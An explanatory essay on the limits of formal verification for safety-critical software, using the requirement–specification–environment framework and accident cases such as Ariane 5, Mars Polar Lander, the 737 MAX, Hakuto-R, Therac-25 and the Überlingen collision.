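# Why Formally Checked Safety-Critical Software Still Fails

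## What a formal check of software proves, and what it assumes

Software is safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people. Such programs steer aircraft, keep trains apart, control radiotherapy machines and shut down nuclear reactors. Other software is high-value because a fault in it can cost large sums of money, as with programs that hold funds on a blockchain. Developers of both kinds of software rely mainly on testing, in which they run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with what they expected. Some also use formal verification, in which they show by mathematical proof or exhaustive analysis that a program, or a model of it, satisfies a written specification under stated assumptions.

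Systems with formally verified software can still fail. Most of the famous software accidents involved code that nobody had formally verified, but they are still relevant here. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates failures caused by programming errors from failures in which the computer works correctly and the software satisfies its specification, but the outcome is still a disaster. A proof about the code establishes only that the code matches its specification, so it protects well against programming errors but offers almost no protection against a wrong specification.

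A requirement is something people need to be true in the world, such as "the barrier is down whenever a train is on the crossing". A specification is a precise statement of how the software must behave at its inputs and outputs, such as "send the lowering command within 5 seconds of the sensor signal". The software interacts directly only with a sensor and a motor switch, not with trains.

### How formal checking differs from testing

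Testing can reveal errors in a program but can rarely prove that it has none, because most programs have too many possible inputs to test. A function with a single 64-bit input has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. Formal methods avoid this problem by analysing the text of the program, or a simplified model of it, instead of running it.

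In theorem proving, the developer attaches logical conditions to a program and proves that the code meets them. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 30 verified systems in use, illustrates this with a square-root routine. The caller must ensure the precondition, x ≥ 0, and the routine must then ensure the postcondition, that the result is at least 0 and |result² − x| ≤ ε for a small tolerance ε. A tool turns the code and its conditions into formulas called verification conditions. Proving them shows that the routine meets its postcondition for every permitted x. Some tools search for the proof automatically. With others, such as Isabelle or Coq, a person guides the proof and a small core of the tool, the proof kernel, checks each step. No tool can settle the correctness of every program, so a failed attempt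 may mean that the code has a bug or only that the tool could not find a proof.

The square-root routine also shows how a specification can differ from what people want. A comment in it describes the result as the root "with precision epsilon", but the postcondition limits the error in the square of the result. With x = 0 and ε = 0.01, a routine that returns 0.09 passes because 0.09² = 0.0081, even though the answer is off by nine times the tolerance. The proof would still succeed, but for a user who needed an accurate root, this is a specification gap, a difference between requirement and specification caused by omission or error.

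Model checking automatically searches all reachable states of a model for one that violates a stated property. Heitmeyer and Lynch (1994), in *The Generalized Railroad Crossing*, describe a train as elsewhere, approaching or on the crossing, and a gate as up, going down, down or going up. Leaving time aside, one train and one gate give 12 combinations, and ten trains and one gate give about 236,000. A model checker would search the combinations that the system's rules make reachable and report any in which a train is on the crossing and the gate is not down, along with the steps that lead there. If it finds none, the property holds for the model. But because the model simplifies the program, the checker may report a fault that the real program does not have. For example, a model that records only whether each number is zero does not distinguish 1 from 2.

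Static analysis by abstract interpretation also replaces exact values with coarser ones, but it does so on the program itself and usually aims at particular kinds of fault, such as division by zero. For example, the analyser might keep only the sign of each variable. The sum of two positive numbers is always positive, so dividing by it is safe. Their difference could be zero, so the analyser raises an alarm if the program divides by it, even if the rest of the program guarantees that the first number is always larger. A sound analysis never misses a fault of the sort it covers, but it doesn't show whether the program computes the right thing.

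The methods also differ in how much human effort they take. In *A Benchmark for Comparing Different Approaches for Specifying and Verifying Real-Time Systems*, Heitmeyer, Labaw and Jeffords (1993) wrote that general-purpose theorem provers usually need considerable human guidance, while model checkers need little. Automation has narrowed that difference. Huang and colleagues report that for iFACTS, a set of tools for British air traffic controllers, the prover proved almost 99 per cent of 152,927 verification conditions without human help.

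A formal proof covers all inputs, but it applies to a description of the program. Testing keeps one advantage because it runs the compiled program on an actual processor, so each test also exercises the compiler, the hardware and the surrounding software, even if only for one input.

### Two obligations

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out the relation between specification and requirement in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). In her own account of the paper, Zave puts its message this way: for requirements, the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing". The condition is short:

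W, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement and S the specification. W stands for the environment assumptions, which are the statements about hardware, physics, people or other software that the proof relies on. The sign ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by logic alone. The letter W comes from *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Gunter, Gunter and colleagues, 2000); Jackson uses E. He insists that the deduction use no other knowledge of the environment. If an engineer has to add "and no train on this line exceeds 120 km/h" to finish the argument, that sentence belongs in W, where others can see and dispute it.

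The program P, running on its machine M, must also satisfy the specification, written M, P ⊢ S. If both conditions hold, the program meets the requirement in any world where W is true.

A team that reports it has formally verified its software has normally proved M, P ⊢ S or some part of it. Huang and colleagues write that the analysis of the reactor protection software at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, formally proved that the software meets its specifications but did not prove that it is safe. Checking that the specification is right for the requirement is a separate job, called validation. Logic can help with validation, since W, S ⊢ R can also be proved, but people have to inspect the actual railway to find out whether W is true of it.

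### A level crossing in numbers

The level crossing is a stock example in this field. Nancy Leveson, a researcher in software safety, devised it, and Heitmeyer, Labaw and Jeffords generalised it into their benchmark. A simple version, with a sensor on the track that signals each approaching train, looks like this:

- R: the barrier is down when a train reaches the crossing.
- W: a train needs at least 30 seconds from the sensor to the crossing, and the barrier needs at most 10 seconds to fall.
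- S: the software starts lowering the barrier within 5 seconds of the sensor signal.

The barrier is down after at most 5 + 10 = 15 seconds. No train arrives before 30 seconds, so R follows, with 15 seconds to spare.

Now the railway puts a faster train on the line, which covers the distance in 12 seconds. In the worst case, the barrier finishes falling 3 seconds after the train arrives. The requirement fails because W is no longer true. The proof is still correct, since R follows from W and S. The software still reacts within 5 seconds, and the proof tool would succeed again if rerun.

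These figures are close to real ones. US rules require at least 20 seconds of warning, according to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA). *Minimum Time*, from the Texas transport department (TxDOT), includes in that period 3 seconds of flashing lights before the gates move and 5 seconds with the gates down before the train comes, which leaves 12 seconds for the descent. W can also be false without a new type of train. Some equipment predicts when a train will arrive, and *Constant warning time*, from the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), lists as a drawback that the prediction may be wrong if the train changes speed after entering the detection circuit.

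The requirement R is also incomplete, because a gate that is always down satisfies it. Heitmeyer, Labaw and Jeffords therefore added a "utility property", which requires the gate to be up except during a set interval before each train arrives and another after it leaves.

Even this was incomplete. Heitmeyer and Lynch noticed that the original problem statement set no lower limit on the interval before arrival. Suppose the fastest train takes 30 seconds to arrive from the sensor, the slowest takes 90, and the gate takes 10 seconds to close. The sensor signal is the same for both trains, so the software must start lowering the gate within 20 seconds of the signal in case the train is fast. A slow train would then arrive at least 70 seconds after the gate started to lower. If a customer allows only 40 seconds, no program can meet the requirement. Earlier groups had little contact with the people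 who posed the problem, and each solved a slightly different version. Heitmeyer knew the application and Lynch knew the proof methods, and they found the omission quickly by working closely together.

Contradictory demands cause problems for the proof as well as for the programmer, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. If the environment assumptions W and the specification S cannot both be true, then W, S ⊢ R holds for every requirement R, and the proof is worthless. For this reason, Zave and Jackson's conditions for finished requirements work, quoted in *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (2015), include a check that the specification is consistent both internally and with the environment.

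### Where failure can enter

The scheme has few parts, and each can be wrong separately.

| Where the fault lies | What it would be at the crossing | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| R misunderstood or incomplete | Nobody considered a car already between the barriers when they come down | Hazard analysis; talking to drivers and railway staff |
| S wrong | S allows 25 seconds before lowering starts, and 25 + 10 is more than 30 | A proof of W, S ⊢ R; a proof about the code alone would not |
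| W false | A train arrives in 12 seconds, or ice slows the barrier to 26 | Measurement on the line, repeated when the line changes |
| Proof tool, compiler or hardware wrong | The compiler mistranslates a correct 5-second timer | Tests of the compiled program; an independent proof checker |
| The failing part was outside the proof | An unverified sensor driver loses the signal | Tests of the whole installation; a wider proof |

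Hazard analysis, in the first row, is a systematic search for the ways a whole system could cause harm. Engineers carry it out before and during design, and they can start without a formal specification.

Some of the assumptions in W deserve more suspicion than others. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* distinguishes properties that hold by natural law from hypotheses that usually hold, such as "handbrakes are never used below temperatures of –50°", and from expectations about what people will do. Only the natural laws can safely go unmonitored. In his running example, a car releases its handbrake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver wants to pull away. But engine speed also rises when the air conditioner starts, so a controller that follows its specification exactly would release the brake even though the driver did not intend to move.

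In that story, the air conditioner and the brake controller both work correctly. This is an unanticipated interaction, which is harmful behaviour that arises from how components, people and surroundings combine, even though each component may meet its own specification. In the scheme, the cause is usually a false or missing statement in W. However, an engineer working on handbrakes has little reason to think about air conditioning.

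Installing a new system can also make its designer's assumptions false. Jackson points out that W has to describe the environment as it will be after installation, and human habits are hard to predict. At railroad crossings, for example, constant warning times can make the signals more credible and so increase compliance, according to FRA. A designer who assumes that drivers obey the signals is therefore assuming something that the design affects.

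The last two rows of the table concern the proof's own foundations. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a proof to hold of the running system but that the proof does not cover: the specification, the proof tool, the compiler, libraries and hardware. It can be large. HACL* is a verified library of cryptographic code, and its users can compile it with CompCert, a compiler that is itself verified. Huang and colleagues trace what else it depends on and find the proof tool, the program that generates the C code, the operating system and the standard C library, all unverified. (Whether a mathematical proof can establish anything about a physical machine is an old dispute among philosophers and computer scientists.)

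The verification boundary is the line between code covered by proofs and code trusted without them. In Quark, an experimental web browser, the proofs cover a kernel of 859 lines but not the browser engine, which has 969,109. The designers confined the engine so that it can reach files and the network only through the kernel, and the proved security properties should hold even if an attacker takes over the engine. The proofs don't guarantee that pages display correctly. Depending on unverified parts is normal, and 22 teams in the survey had to do so. Researchers have found bugs on both sides of the boundary.

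### What certification asks for

Regulators generally do not require proofs. In civil aviation, the main standard for onboard software is DO-178C, published in 2011. Under a supplement, DO-333, a manufacturer may use formal analysis to meet some objectives that it would otherwise meet by review or testing, but it must still test the software on the target computer. In European rail, EN 50128 recommends formal methods at the lower safety integrity levels and highly recommends them at the two highest. A supplier may leave out a highly recommended technique if it justifies the choice. EN 50716, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, does not make formal methods compulsory either.

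Huang and colleagues report that earlier surveys of systems built with two formal methods found regulators apparently sceptical of theorem proving and strong static analysis in critical software. Suppliers that use proof seldom apply it to a whole system. On the Eurofighter Typhoon, a military aircraft outside the civil standards, the verification covered about 35,000 lines of code for the control laws, which turn the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces. An approval has to cover the complete aircraft or railway, and the evidence for everything outside the proved part is still testing, review and experience in service.

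## Accident investigations: specifications that were wrong or incomplete

Accident reports give some of the most detailed public accounts of how a specification can be wrong. The four cases here are a rocket, a Mars lander, an airliner and a Moon lander. As far as the published investigations show, nobody had formally verified the software involved in any of them, so they are not failures of formal verification. But if someone had tried to prove the code correct against the specification of the time, the proof would probably have succeeded in most of these cases, although for two of them the answer depends on how the engineer filled in something that the documents left open.

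### Ariane 5 flight 501

Ariane 5, a European launcher, made its first flight on 4 June 1996 and broke up about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) reports the findings of the inquiry board, which Lions chaired. The rocket measured its orientation and movement with an inertial unit, which contained gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer. It carried a second unit with identical hardware and software as a backup. The units' design was almost unchanged from the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

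Part of the unit's software aligned it before launch by working out which way was down and which way was north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off. On Ariane 4 it still ran for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets could share software.

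The failure then went as follows:

1. The alignment function calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value became much larger than the developers had expected.
2. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold nothing above 32,767. About 30 seconds after lift-off the value passed that limit, and the computer raised an exception, an error signal that interrupts the program.
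3. The specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting a failure, storing the details and shutting down its processor. The backup unit did this first, and the active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later.
4. The active unit sent out a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer read as flight data. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters tore away and the self-destruct system fired.

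The alignment function was due to switch itself off about ten seconds later.

The developers had considered the risk of an overflow. They could not add a check to every conversion because they aimed to use at most 80 per cent of the computer's capacity. They examined each operation that could raise an exception, found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they judged that physics limited the values or that the safety margin was large. That judgement was correct for Ariane 4. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in this analysis, and the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification.

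The shutdown rule also rested on the Ariane engineers' assumption that any fault would be a random hardware fault. Switching off a faulty unit and using its twin makes sense for such faults, but a design error affects both units at once. Lions points out that the supplier was only following the specification it had received.

A proof that the unit shuts down after any exception would have succeeded, because the unit did exactly that. Proving that the conversion never overflows requires an assumption about velocity. That proof would succeed with Ariane 4's velocities but fail with Ariane 5's. The specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory, so an engineer who needed a velocity range would probably have used the trusted one from Ariane 4.

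Static analysis has the same limitation. After the accident, researchers analysed the Ariane code by abstract interpretation, making it the first large program to be analysed this way. Such an analyser tracks the range of each variable, and without a limit on velocity it would raise an alarm at the unprotected conversion. However, the developers had already identified that conversion as a risk in their review. They had dismissed the risk for a reason that was no longer true, and only the flight path could have shown them that. The inquiry board recommended that engineers verify the range of every variable and identify the assumptions the code makes about the values it receives.

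In "Put it in the contract: The lessons of Ariane" (1997), Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer called the Ariane 5 failure a reuse error. They argued that the routine should have carried a precondition stating the largest horizontal bias it could accept, so that any team reusing it would see the limit. Ken Garlington, a software engineer, replied in a critique of their article that this would probably not have helped. Developers who were sure that the value could not get so large had little reason to write the precondition. Testing would have exposed a violation only if someone had run the Ariane 5 trajectory, and nobody did. If the software had checked the precondition in flight, the violation would have raised an exception and led to the same shutdown.

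Gérard Le Lann, also in 1997, attributed the failure to systems engineering. He argued that the designers should have made the range of horizontal velocity an explicit requirement, should have designed the alignment task to stop at lift-off, and should not have assumed that at most one inertial unit would fail. The inquiry board's findings partly support Jézéquel and Meyer, because the volume of project documents had hidden the decision about the three variables from outside reviewers. But Le Lann's account fits the record best, because a written limit is useful only to someone who can compare it with the trajectory, which the partners had left out of the specification.

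### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting, as planned, shortly before it entered the Martian atmosphere on 3 December 1999, and was never heard from again. To save money, the project had decided not to send data during the descent, so investigators had to reconstruct the cause from designs and ground tests. In its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000), the Special Review Board of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, had little doubt that the software had shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the ground. The evidence is weaker than for Ariane, where investigators recovered both inertial units. *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews, warns that no flight data corroborate the finding and that other causes remain possible.

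Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of contact, or the lander might tip over. The software therefore read the sensors every 10 milliseconds and treated two positive readings in a row from any one leg as a touchdown.

The lander's legs unfolded at a height of about 1,500 metres, and the jolt could trigger the touchdown sensors for between 5 and 33 milliseconds. Any false signal of 20 milliseconds or more was certain to produce two positive readings, which the software recorded as a touchdown and never cleared. About a minute later, when the radar detected that the lander was 40 metres up, the software checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position. The jolt was over by then, so the sensors passed the check. The software then acted on the old touchdown record and shut down the engines.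 The lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second.

The JPL Special Review Board traced the error to the system requirements and the software specification. The system requirements called for the software to start reading the sensors before the lander entered the atmosphere, to keep the load on the processor constant. They also prohibited using the readings until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, a figure later changed to 40. When engineers copied these requirements into the software specification, they left out the second one, and the programmers and testers worked from the incomplete version. Even the original requirement did not mention false signals from the legs, although it was meant to guard against them.

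The software specification required a landing signal after two consecutive positive readings from a good sensor, but it did not specify when those readings had to occur. The code met that requirement, so a proof would probably have passed. Restoring the missing instruction might not have been enough to expose the fault. If an engineer had formalised it as "the engines never shut down above 40 metres", the faulty code would still have satisfied it, because the code waits for the radar. For the proof to fail, the specification would have had to require that the shutdown depend only on readings taken below 40 metres. The repair was a single line of code that resets the touchdown record each time the software reads the sensors.

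People on the project had several chances to find the problem. A test of the leg mechanism on 16 June 1997 showed the false signals. Two weeks later, a group reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about the false signals. In June 1998 the team unfolded the legs with the flight software running, but the sensors were wired wrongly because of an error in a drawing. The technicians corrected the wiring but did not repeat the test.

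Shortly before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior specialists analyzed the hazards of the descent and listed a premature touchdown signal among the possible failures. The contractor, Lockheed Martin, described the design and testing of the software to them, and they were satisfied. Formal analysis could have helped, because the specialists had identified the right hazard but relied on a description of the code to rule it out. A model checker could have checked whether the engines could stop while no leg was touching the ground, and it would have found the sequence that led to this if the model allowed brief false signals. An engineer eventually found the sequence by accident while testing the lander planned for 2001, when he pressed the touchdown button too early and released it, and the engine shutdown command still followed.

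### Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 (Lion Air flight 610) and March 2019 (Ethiopian Airlines flight 302), killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. These engines tended to lift the nose at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS countered this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. In the first design, MCAS worked only at high speed and needed both a high angle of attack and a high g-force. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds, where the controls have less effect, removed the g-force condition, and raised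 the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation.

The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. If the pilots countered MCAS with the trim switches on the control column, it could start again five seconds after they let go. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its final report on the Lion Air crash (2019) that the left sensor was reading 21 degrees higher than the right. The crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control.

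Boeing's engineers had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. They rated the hazard as "major", a category well short of catastrophic, because they expected pilots to recognise the movement and correct it quickly. According to the final report of the US House transportation committee (2020), Boeing assumed a response time of four seconds. One of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 2019, other simulator tests had been too easy because Boeing reproduced the stabiliser movement but not the failed sensor behind it. The pilots in those tests did not have to deal with the shaking control column and the airspeed and altitude warnings that the same fault sets off.

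Nothing in these investigations suggests that anyone had formally verified MCAS. If someone had tried to prove that it commands nose-down movement when the selected sensor's reading exceeds a threshold in manual flight with the flaps up, the proof would very likely have succeeded. The false assumptions were about the environment, namely that the sensor reading matched the real angle and that pilots would correct any error in time. The second is an expectation about people, in van Lamsweerde's sense of the term.

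A proof that allowed for a failed sensor would have shown that MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight, but Boeing already knew that. The company had accepted the risk because of its assumption about pilots, and the design would have passed a proof that made the same assumption. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once for each high-angle event.

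### Hakuto-R Mission 1

The Japanese company ispace tried to land its Hakuto-R spacecraft on the Moon on 26 April 2023. In this case the software rejected a correct sensor reading. ispace (2023) published its findings a month later in a press release, which is much shorter than the other reports and not from an independent body.

During the descent, the lander's software compared the measured altitude with an estimate. If the two differed widely, a filter treated the measurement as a sensor fault and ignored it. The designers had included the filter to keep the lander stable if the sensor failed. When the lander flew over the rim of a crater, the ground dropped by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude rose sharply. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, identifies the crater as Atlas and notes that the laser rangefinder had measured the change correctly.

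The filter rejected the reading and kept blocking the sensor. The lander slowed to less than 1 metre per second, as planned, and its estimated altitude reached zero while it was still about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

ispace had changed the landing site after the critical design review, the point at which a project normally fixes its detailed design, in February 2021. The company names this change as a major contributing factor, because it affected the plan for verification and validation. The team ran many landing simulations, but these did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route.

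The press release does not mention formal verification, but a proof that the filter rejects any measurement too far from the estimate would have succeeded, because the filter did that. The filter relied on an unstated assumption about the environment, that only a broken sensor could produce such a large difference. Software cannot easily check this from altitude readings alone, since a jump of 3 kilometres looks the same whether the sensor has failed or the ground has dropped. The lander would need a terrain map or a second instrument to tell the two apart.

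### What the four cases share

In all four cases, the software followed a rule that was written down or deliberately designed, but the rule was wrong for the situation. Three of the cases followed a change that made an old assumption false: Ariane 5 flew a different path from Ariane 4, MCAS gained more control over the stabiliser, and Hakuto-R got a new landing site. In the fourth, Mars Polar Lander, some engineers had information that never reached the software specification.

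The harmful behaviour also came from features meant to make the systems safer or more reliable. The inertial units shut down to let a healthy backup take over. Mars Polar Lander read its sensors early because uneven processor load had caused trouble on other missions. MCAS was meant to make the aircraft handle predictably near a stall, and Hakuto-R's filter was meant to protect against a broken sensor. Each feature addressed a particular kind of failure but caused harm in a situation its designers had not planned for.

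No simple rule about sensors would have prevented all four accidents. MCAS needed stricter checks on its sensor readings, but Hakuto-R's filter was so strict that it rejected correct readings. Mars Polar Lander did test its sensors for faults, but only after the false signal had ended.

On Ariane, Mars Polar Lander and the 737 MAX, engineers had identified the hazard in advance and decided that it was under control. The same mistake can be made in formal verification. A proof tool can flag a conversion that might overflow or a single sensor that might fail, but if engineers respond to the warning with a false assumption, the tool will accept it and the proof will pass.

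### The limits of accident reports as evidence

Hindsight makes a missing requirement look more obvious than it was. In *Software Error Incident Categorizations in Aerospace*, a NASA study of 47 incidents, Prokop (2023) acknowledges that it is much easier to know what code to add after an accident than to predict the failure. The Ariane inquiry board accepted that errors of this type are hard to spot among the thousands of potential problems reviewers dealt with. The hypothetical proofs above also rely on hindsight, because the property that would have caught the Mars Polar Lander error is easy to write once the error is known.

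Accident reports are also a selective sample, because they cover systems that failed and contain little about similar systems that did not. Ariane 4 flew with the same unprotected conversion and never had this failure, because its trajectory kept the value within the limit. An unknown number of other systems may have specification gaps that never cause harm. Prokop included incidents in which the software behaved unexpectedly and could perhaps, in hindsight, have been written differently. A collection chosen this way will contain many cases where a better specification would have helped. Four famous accidents are an even more selective sample and cannot show how common such causes are.

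The accident reports also cannot show whether formal verification reduces accidents, because none of the four systems had been formally verified. Supporters of formal methods can fairly argue that writing a precise specification makes engineers ask questions they would otherwise skip, such as how large the horizontal bias can get. The Ariane engineers did ask that question, but got the answer wrong. On Mars Polar Lander, nobody seems to have asked when the two sensor readings had to occur, and writing a formal specification might have led someone to ask. The reports cannot show how often it would have that effect.

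Investigators have to choose how far back to trace the causes of a failure. For Mars Polar Lander, the JPL Special Review Board emphasised the instruction that engineers failed to copy. It also found staff working 60 hours a week, and in a few cases 80, with many key technical areas covered by one person. A second, outside panel, whose report SpaceNews carried as *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, started from the lack of any software requirement to clear false signals. It also estimated that the failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA’s Mars Missions*. Each starting point suggests a different remedy, from better tracking of requirements to a larger budget.

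The choice can also depend on who is investigating. ispace examined its own mission, and JPL appointed the board that reviewed the loss of a JPL lander. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash, national agencies disagreed openly. Ethiopian investigators blamed the false sensor reading on electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB thought an object, probably a bird, had hit the sensor, and it objected that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to the crew's actions. Both accepted that MCAS had responded to a false reading, so the software's role is better established than the cause of that reading or the crew's part in the crash.

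## Accident investigations: interactions that testing had not exercised

The fault in the Mars lander was in a single piece of software, but in the next five cases the harm came from interactions between parts: tasks sharing one computer, a controller and an automatic warning, a capsule and its rocket, three copies of one program, and a flight computer and its surroundings. As far as the public record shows, researchers had formally analysed a specification for only one of these systems, and they worked on an older version.

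### Therac-25

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that could treat patients with either electrons or X-rays. According to Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), the machine gave six people massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody ever officially investigated the accidents, so only partial information exists about how AECL developed and checked the software.

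To produce X-rays, the machine fired electrons at a metal target, which took a beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment. A turntable swung the right equipment into the beam's path. The worst hazard was therefore the strong beam with no target in front of it, and this happened twice at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in the spring of 1986:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back up and changed it to "e" for electrons.
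2. One software task had already begun to set the magnets for X-rays, which took about eight seconds. It should have looked for corrections during all of that time, but it cleared a flag too early and so looked only at the start.
3. A different task did pick up the correction and moved the turntable to the electron position.
4. The screen showed the right treatment, so the operator started it, and the beam came out at X-ray strength.

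The machine then stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the documentation explained only as a "dose input 2" error. The first time this happened, the operator pressed the key to proceed, and the beam fired again.

The last accident, in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. A set-up routine added one to a variable each time it ran, and any value except zero meant that the turntable position still needed checking. The one-byte variable could hold only 0 to 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button just as the variable rolled over, while the turntable was in the position meant only for aligning the patient with a light.

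AECL had reused software from its earlier machines in the Therac-25. According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-20 contained the same error that caused the Texas accidents, but it also had hardware interlocks, separate circuits that limited the effects. On that machine the error could blow a fuse. AECL left the interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on the software. Years of safe use of the older machines were therefore evidence only about the software and interlocks together.

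Testing had not included a fast typist. After the first Texas accident, AECL's engineers tried to reproduce the fault and could not. After the second, the hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced it once they found that the operator had to finish the correction within the eight seconds. She had entered enough treatments to do this easily, but someone working carefully through a test plan would probably have been too slow. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had excluded software errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them.

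Leveson and Turner describe no formal verification of the Therac-25. It would have been a good candidate, because the faults lay in a few tasks sharing a few variables. A model checker covers every possible timing of an operator's correction, however unlikely, and an engineer could have written the property to check ("the strong beam never fires without the target in place") before any accident. The machine was unusual in this respect. Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents involve errors in the requirements, such as omissions and mishandled environmental conditions, rather than coding errors. The Therac-25, the best-known case, therefore makes formal verification look more widely useful than the rest of the record does.

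### TCAS II and the Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both carried a Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which works independently of air traffic control. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates every second the time until their closest approach. At cruising altitude, it warns the crew of traffic 48 seconds before that point. At 35 seconds, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb or descend, and the two aircraft's units coordinate so that the crews receive opposite instructions.

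The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders. This timeline comes from BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Time (UTC) | Controller in Zurich | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | | TCAS: "traffic" | TCAS: "traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend | | |
| 21:34:56 | Finishes the call | Starts down; TCAS: "climb" | TCAS: "descend" |
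| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction | Acknowledges it, keeps descending | Descending |
| 21:35:10 | | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | Does not hear the Boeing | | Reports "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. Both aircraft descended about 1,100 feet from 36,000 feet before they collided.

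Either the controller's instruction or the TCAS advisories would probably have prevented the collision on their own. The BFU judged that the controller's instruction, although late, would still have worked if TCAS had not reacted. The controller could not know that TCAS had reacted, because nobody had activated the link that could send its advisories to the ground automatically, and another aircraft's call drowned out the Boeing crew's report. He was also working two radar positions alone, and maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried eleven times to phone him, but could not get through.

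The rules did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. Under one annex of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), crews had to avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, but ICAO's operating procedures described TCAS as an aid and left pilots free to use their "best judgement". The BFU counted these incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the systemic causes. FlightGlobal quoted the BFU as saying that, with version 7 of TCAS II, the only procedure after a resolution advisory is to follow it.

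TCAS II is the one system here with a history of formal analysis. Leveson and her colleagues wrote its requirements as a state machine in RSML (Requirements State Machine Language). Mats Heimdahl and Leveson then used a program to check this specification in *Completeness and Consistency in Hierarchical State-Based Requirements* (1996). From each state, a set of conditions g₁ to gₙ determines what the system does next. The specification is complete if g₁ ∨ g₂ ∨ … ∨ gₙ is always true, so that every case has a rule. If one rule covers height differences below 600 feet and another covers those above 600, for example, a difference of exactly 600 feet has no rule. The specification is consistent if no two of the conditions can be true together, so that the rules never prescribe two different things.

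Learmount reported from the BFU's findings that both aircraft carried serviceable Version 7 units. The Version 7 standard came out at the end of 1997, more than a year after Heimdahl and Leveson's paper, so they must have analysed an earlier specification, or at most a draft. Their analysis therefore cannot count as a check of the logic in use on the aircraft that night.

The same analysis of Version 7 would not have prevented the collision either. The specification describes what TCAS does with the heights and distances it receives, and does not cover the controller. It also assumes that a crew follows its advisory. This is an environment assumption, so the specification's completeness and consistency do not depend on whether it is true.

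The specification included the logic for reversing an advisory. According to the BFU, Version 7 could reverse its initial advice when a situation changed, which here would have meant telling the Boeing to climb once the Tupolev was plainly descending. Instead, each unit strengthened its first advice. A rule that keeps the original direction when both aircraft are descending is complete and consistent, so a check for those two properties would pass it. To catch the problem, someone would have had to state a further property, such as "if one crew does the opposite of its advisory, the other crew's advisory changes". Version 7.1, from 2008, added logic of this sort after safety work by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation.

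Testing needed to include an encounter in which one crew did not follow its TCAS. This was plausible, because in January 2001 two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction instead of its TCAS. Pilots can also rehearse such conflicts in simulator exercises that reproduce a whole flight, including its distractions. The BFU found that none of the Tupolev's crew had done such an exercise, although four of the five had had TCAS training.

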